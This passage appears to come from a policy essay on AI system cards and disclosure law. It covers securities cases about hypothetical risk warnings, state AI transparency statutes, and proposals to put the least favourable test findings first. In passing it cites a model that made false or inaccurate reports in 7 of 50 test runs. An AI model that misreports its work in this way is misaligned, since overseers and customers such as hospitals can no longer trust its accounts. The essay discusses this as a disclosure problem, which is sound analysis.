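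The Facebook case shows how a generic warning can mislead once the event it warns of has happened. *The Risk in Disclosing Risk Factors* (2024) quotes the appeals court's objection that Facebook presented the risk of improper access to users' data as "purely hypothetical when that exact risk had already transpired". Bracewell's *Triggers and Risks* (2025) explains that the Supreme Court never settled whether companies must disclose that a risk has already materialised.

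In June 2026 ON24, which sells webinar software, asked the Court to take up the question again. Its *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026) claimed that the appeals courts disagree about when a hypothetical warning misleads. ON24 has every reason to exaggerate the disagreement because it wants the Court to hear its case, but the petition shows that American companies can't yet be sure what the law requires.

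If an event has already happened, the report should describe it in the past tense and include a number. For example, "may occasionally make inaccurate statements" becomes "made inaccurate statements in 7 of 50 runs". Before publication, the editor can search the summary for "may", "could" and "might" and ask the testing staff whether each event described has already occurred. Some of those words will be right, because many risks are hypothetical.

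### Whether scrutiny makes companies publish less

Developers and some of their defenders argue that criticizing companies for disclosing a risk in the wrong place will teach them not to disclose it at all. American fraud law already encourages this, since a company that says less about a hazard gives investors less to sue over. The SEC's disclosure requirements partly counter this, though Langevoort considers them inconsistent and inadequate.

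The state AI laws require a large developer to publish its catastrophic-risk summaries, however much criticism they attract. Beyond that, the California and Illinois laws say only that developers are "encouraged, but not required" to match the industry's best practices, and New York's act doesn't include even that encouragement. The laws probably don't require a developer to publish the update model's false reports, the work on model welfare or most of the alignment results in a long card, so the developer is free to cut them. The objection is therefore strongest for the findings that critics most often accuse companies of burying.

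A limit on length would make this worse. Suppose a state capped system cards at 100 pages and the update model's developer had to cut 140 of its 240. It would keep the summaries the law requires, and probably the benchmark scores that sell the product. It would cut the test logs on page 230, and could easily cut the footnote on page 171 because no rule protects it. Outsiders would lose that information and any way to check the remaining claims.

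Regulators can regulate the order of a document's contents without limiting its length. California could amend its paragraph on larger documents so that a system card counts as compliance only if the required summaries come first and the least favourable results are as prominent as the best ones. The developer could still publish another 230 pages. New York's officials might be able to do part of this without a new law, since they can consider additional publication requirements that would help transparency. They probably couldn't override the existing paragraph, but they could perhaps require a separate one-page notice of the most serious findings.

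If a rule requires the worst findings to come first, developers have to decide which finding is worst, and they will worry about being punished if they guess wrong. The exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith offers a model for protecting them. A developer that recorded its reasons for the ranking and tested the summary on readers should not be punished even if a finding on page 171 later turned out to be the most important. Companies might also challenge a mandatory first page as compelled speech, which American courts restrict.

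A stronger version of the objection is that developers will stop looking for bad news if they have to put it on the first page. A company that never runs long tests won't find the 7 false reports. Layout rules can't fix that, and the state laws let large developers write the frameworks that determine which catastrophic-risk assessments they run. But a developer that weakens its framework has to publish and justify the change, and outside testers such as METR can look for failures that the developer would prefer not to find. Developers also have their own reasons to run these tests, since a company that sells a model to hospitals would rather learn about false reports from its own staff before a customer sues.
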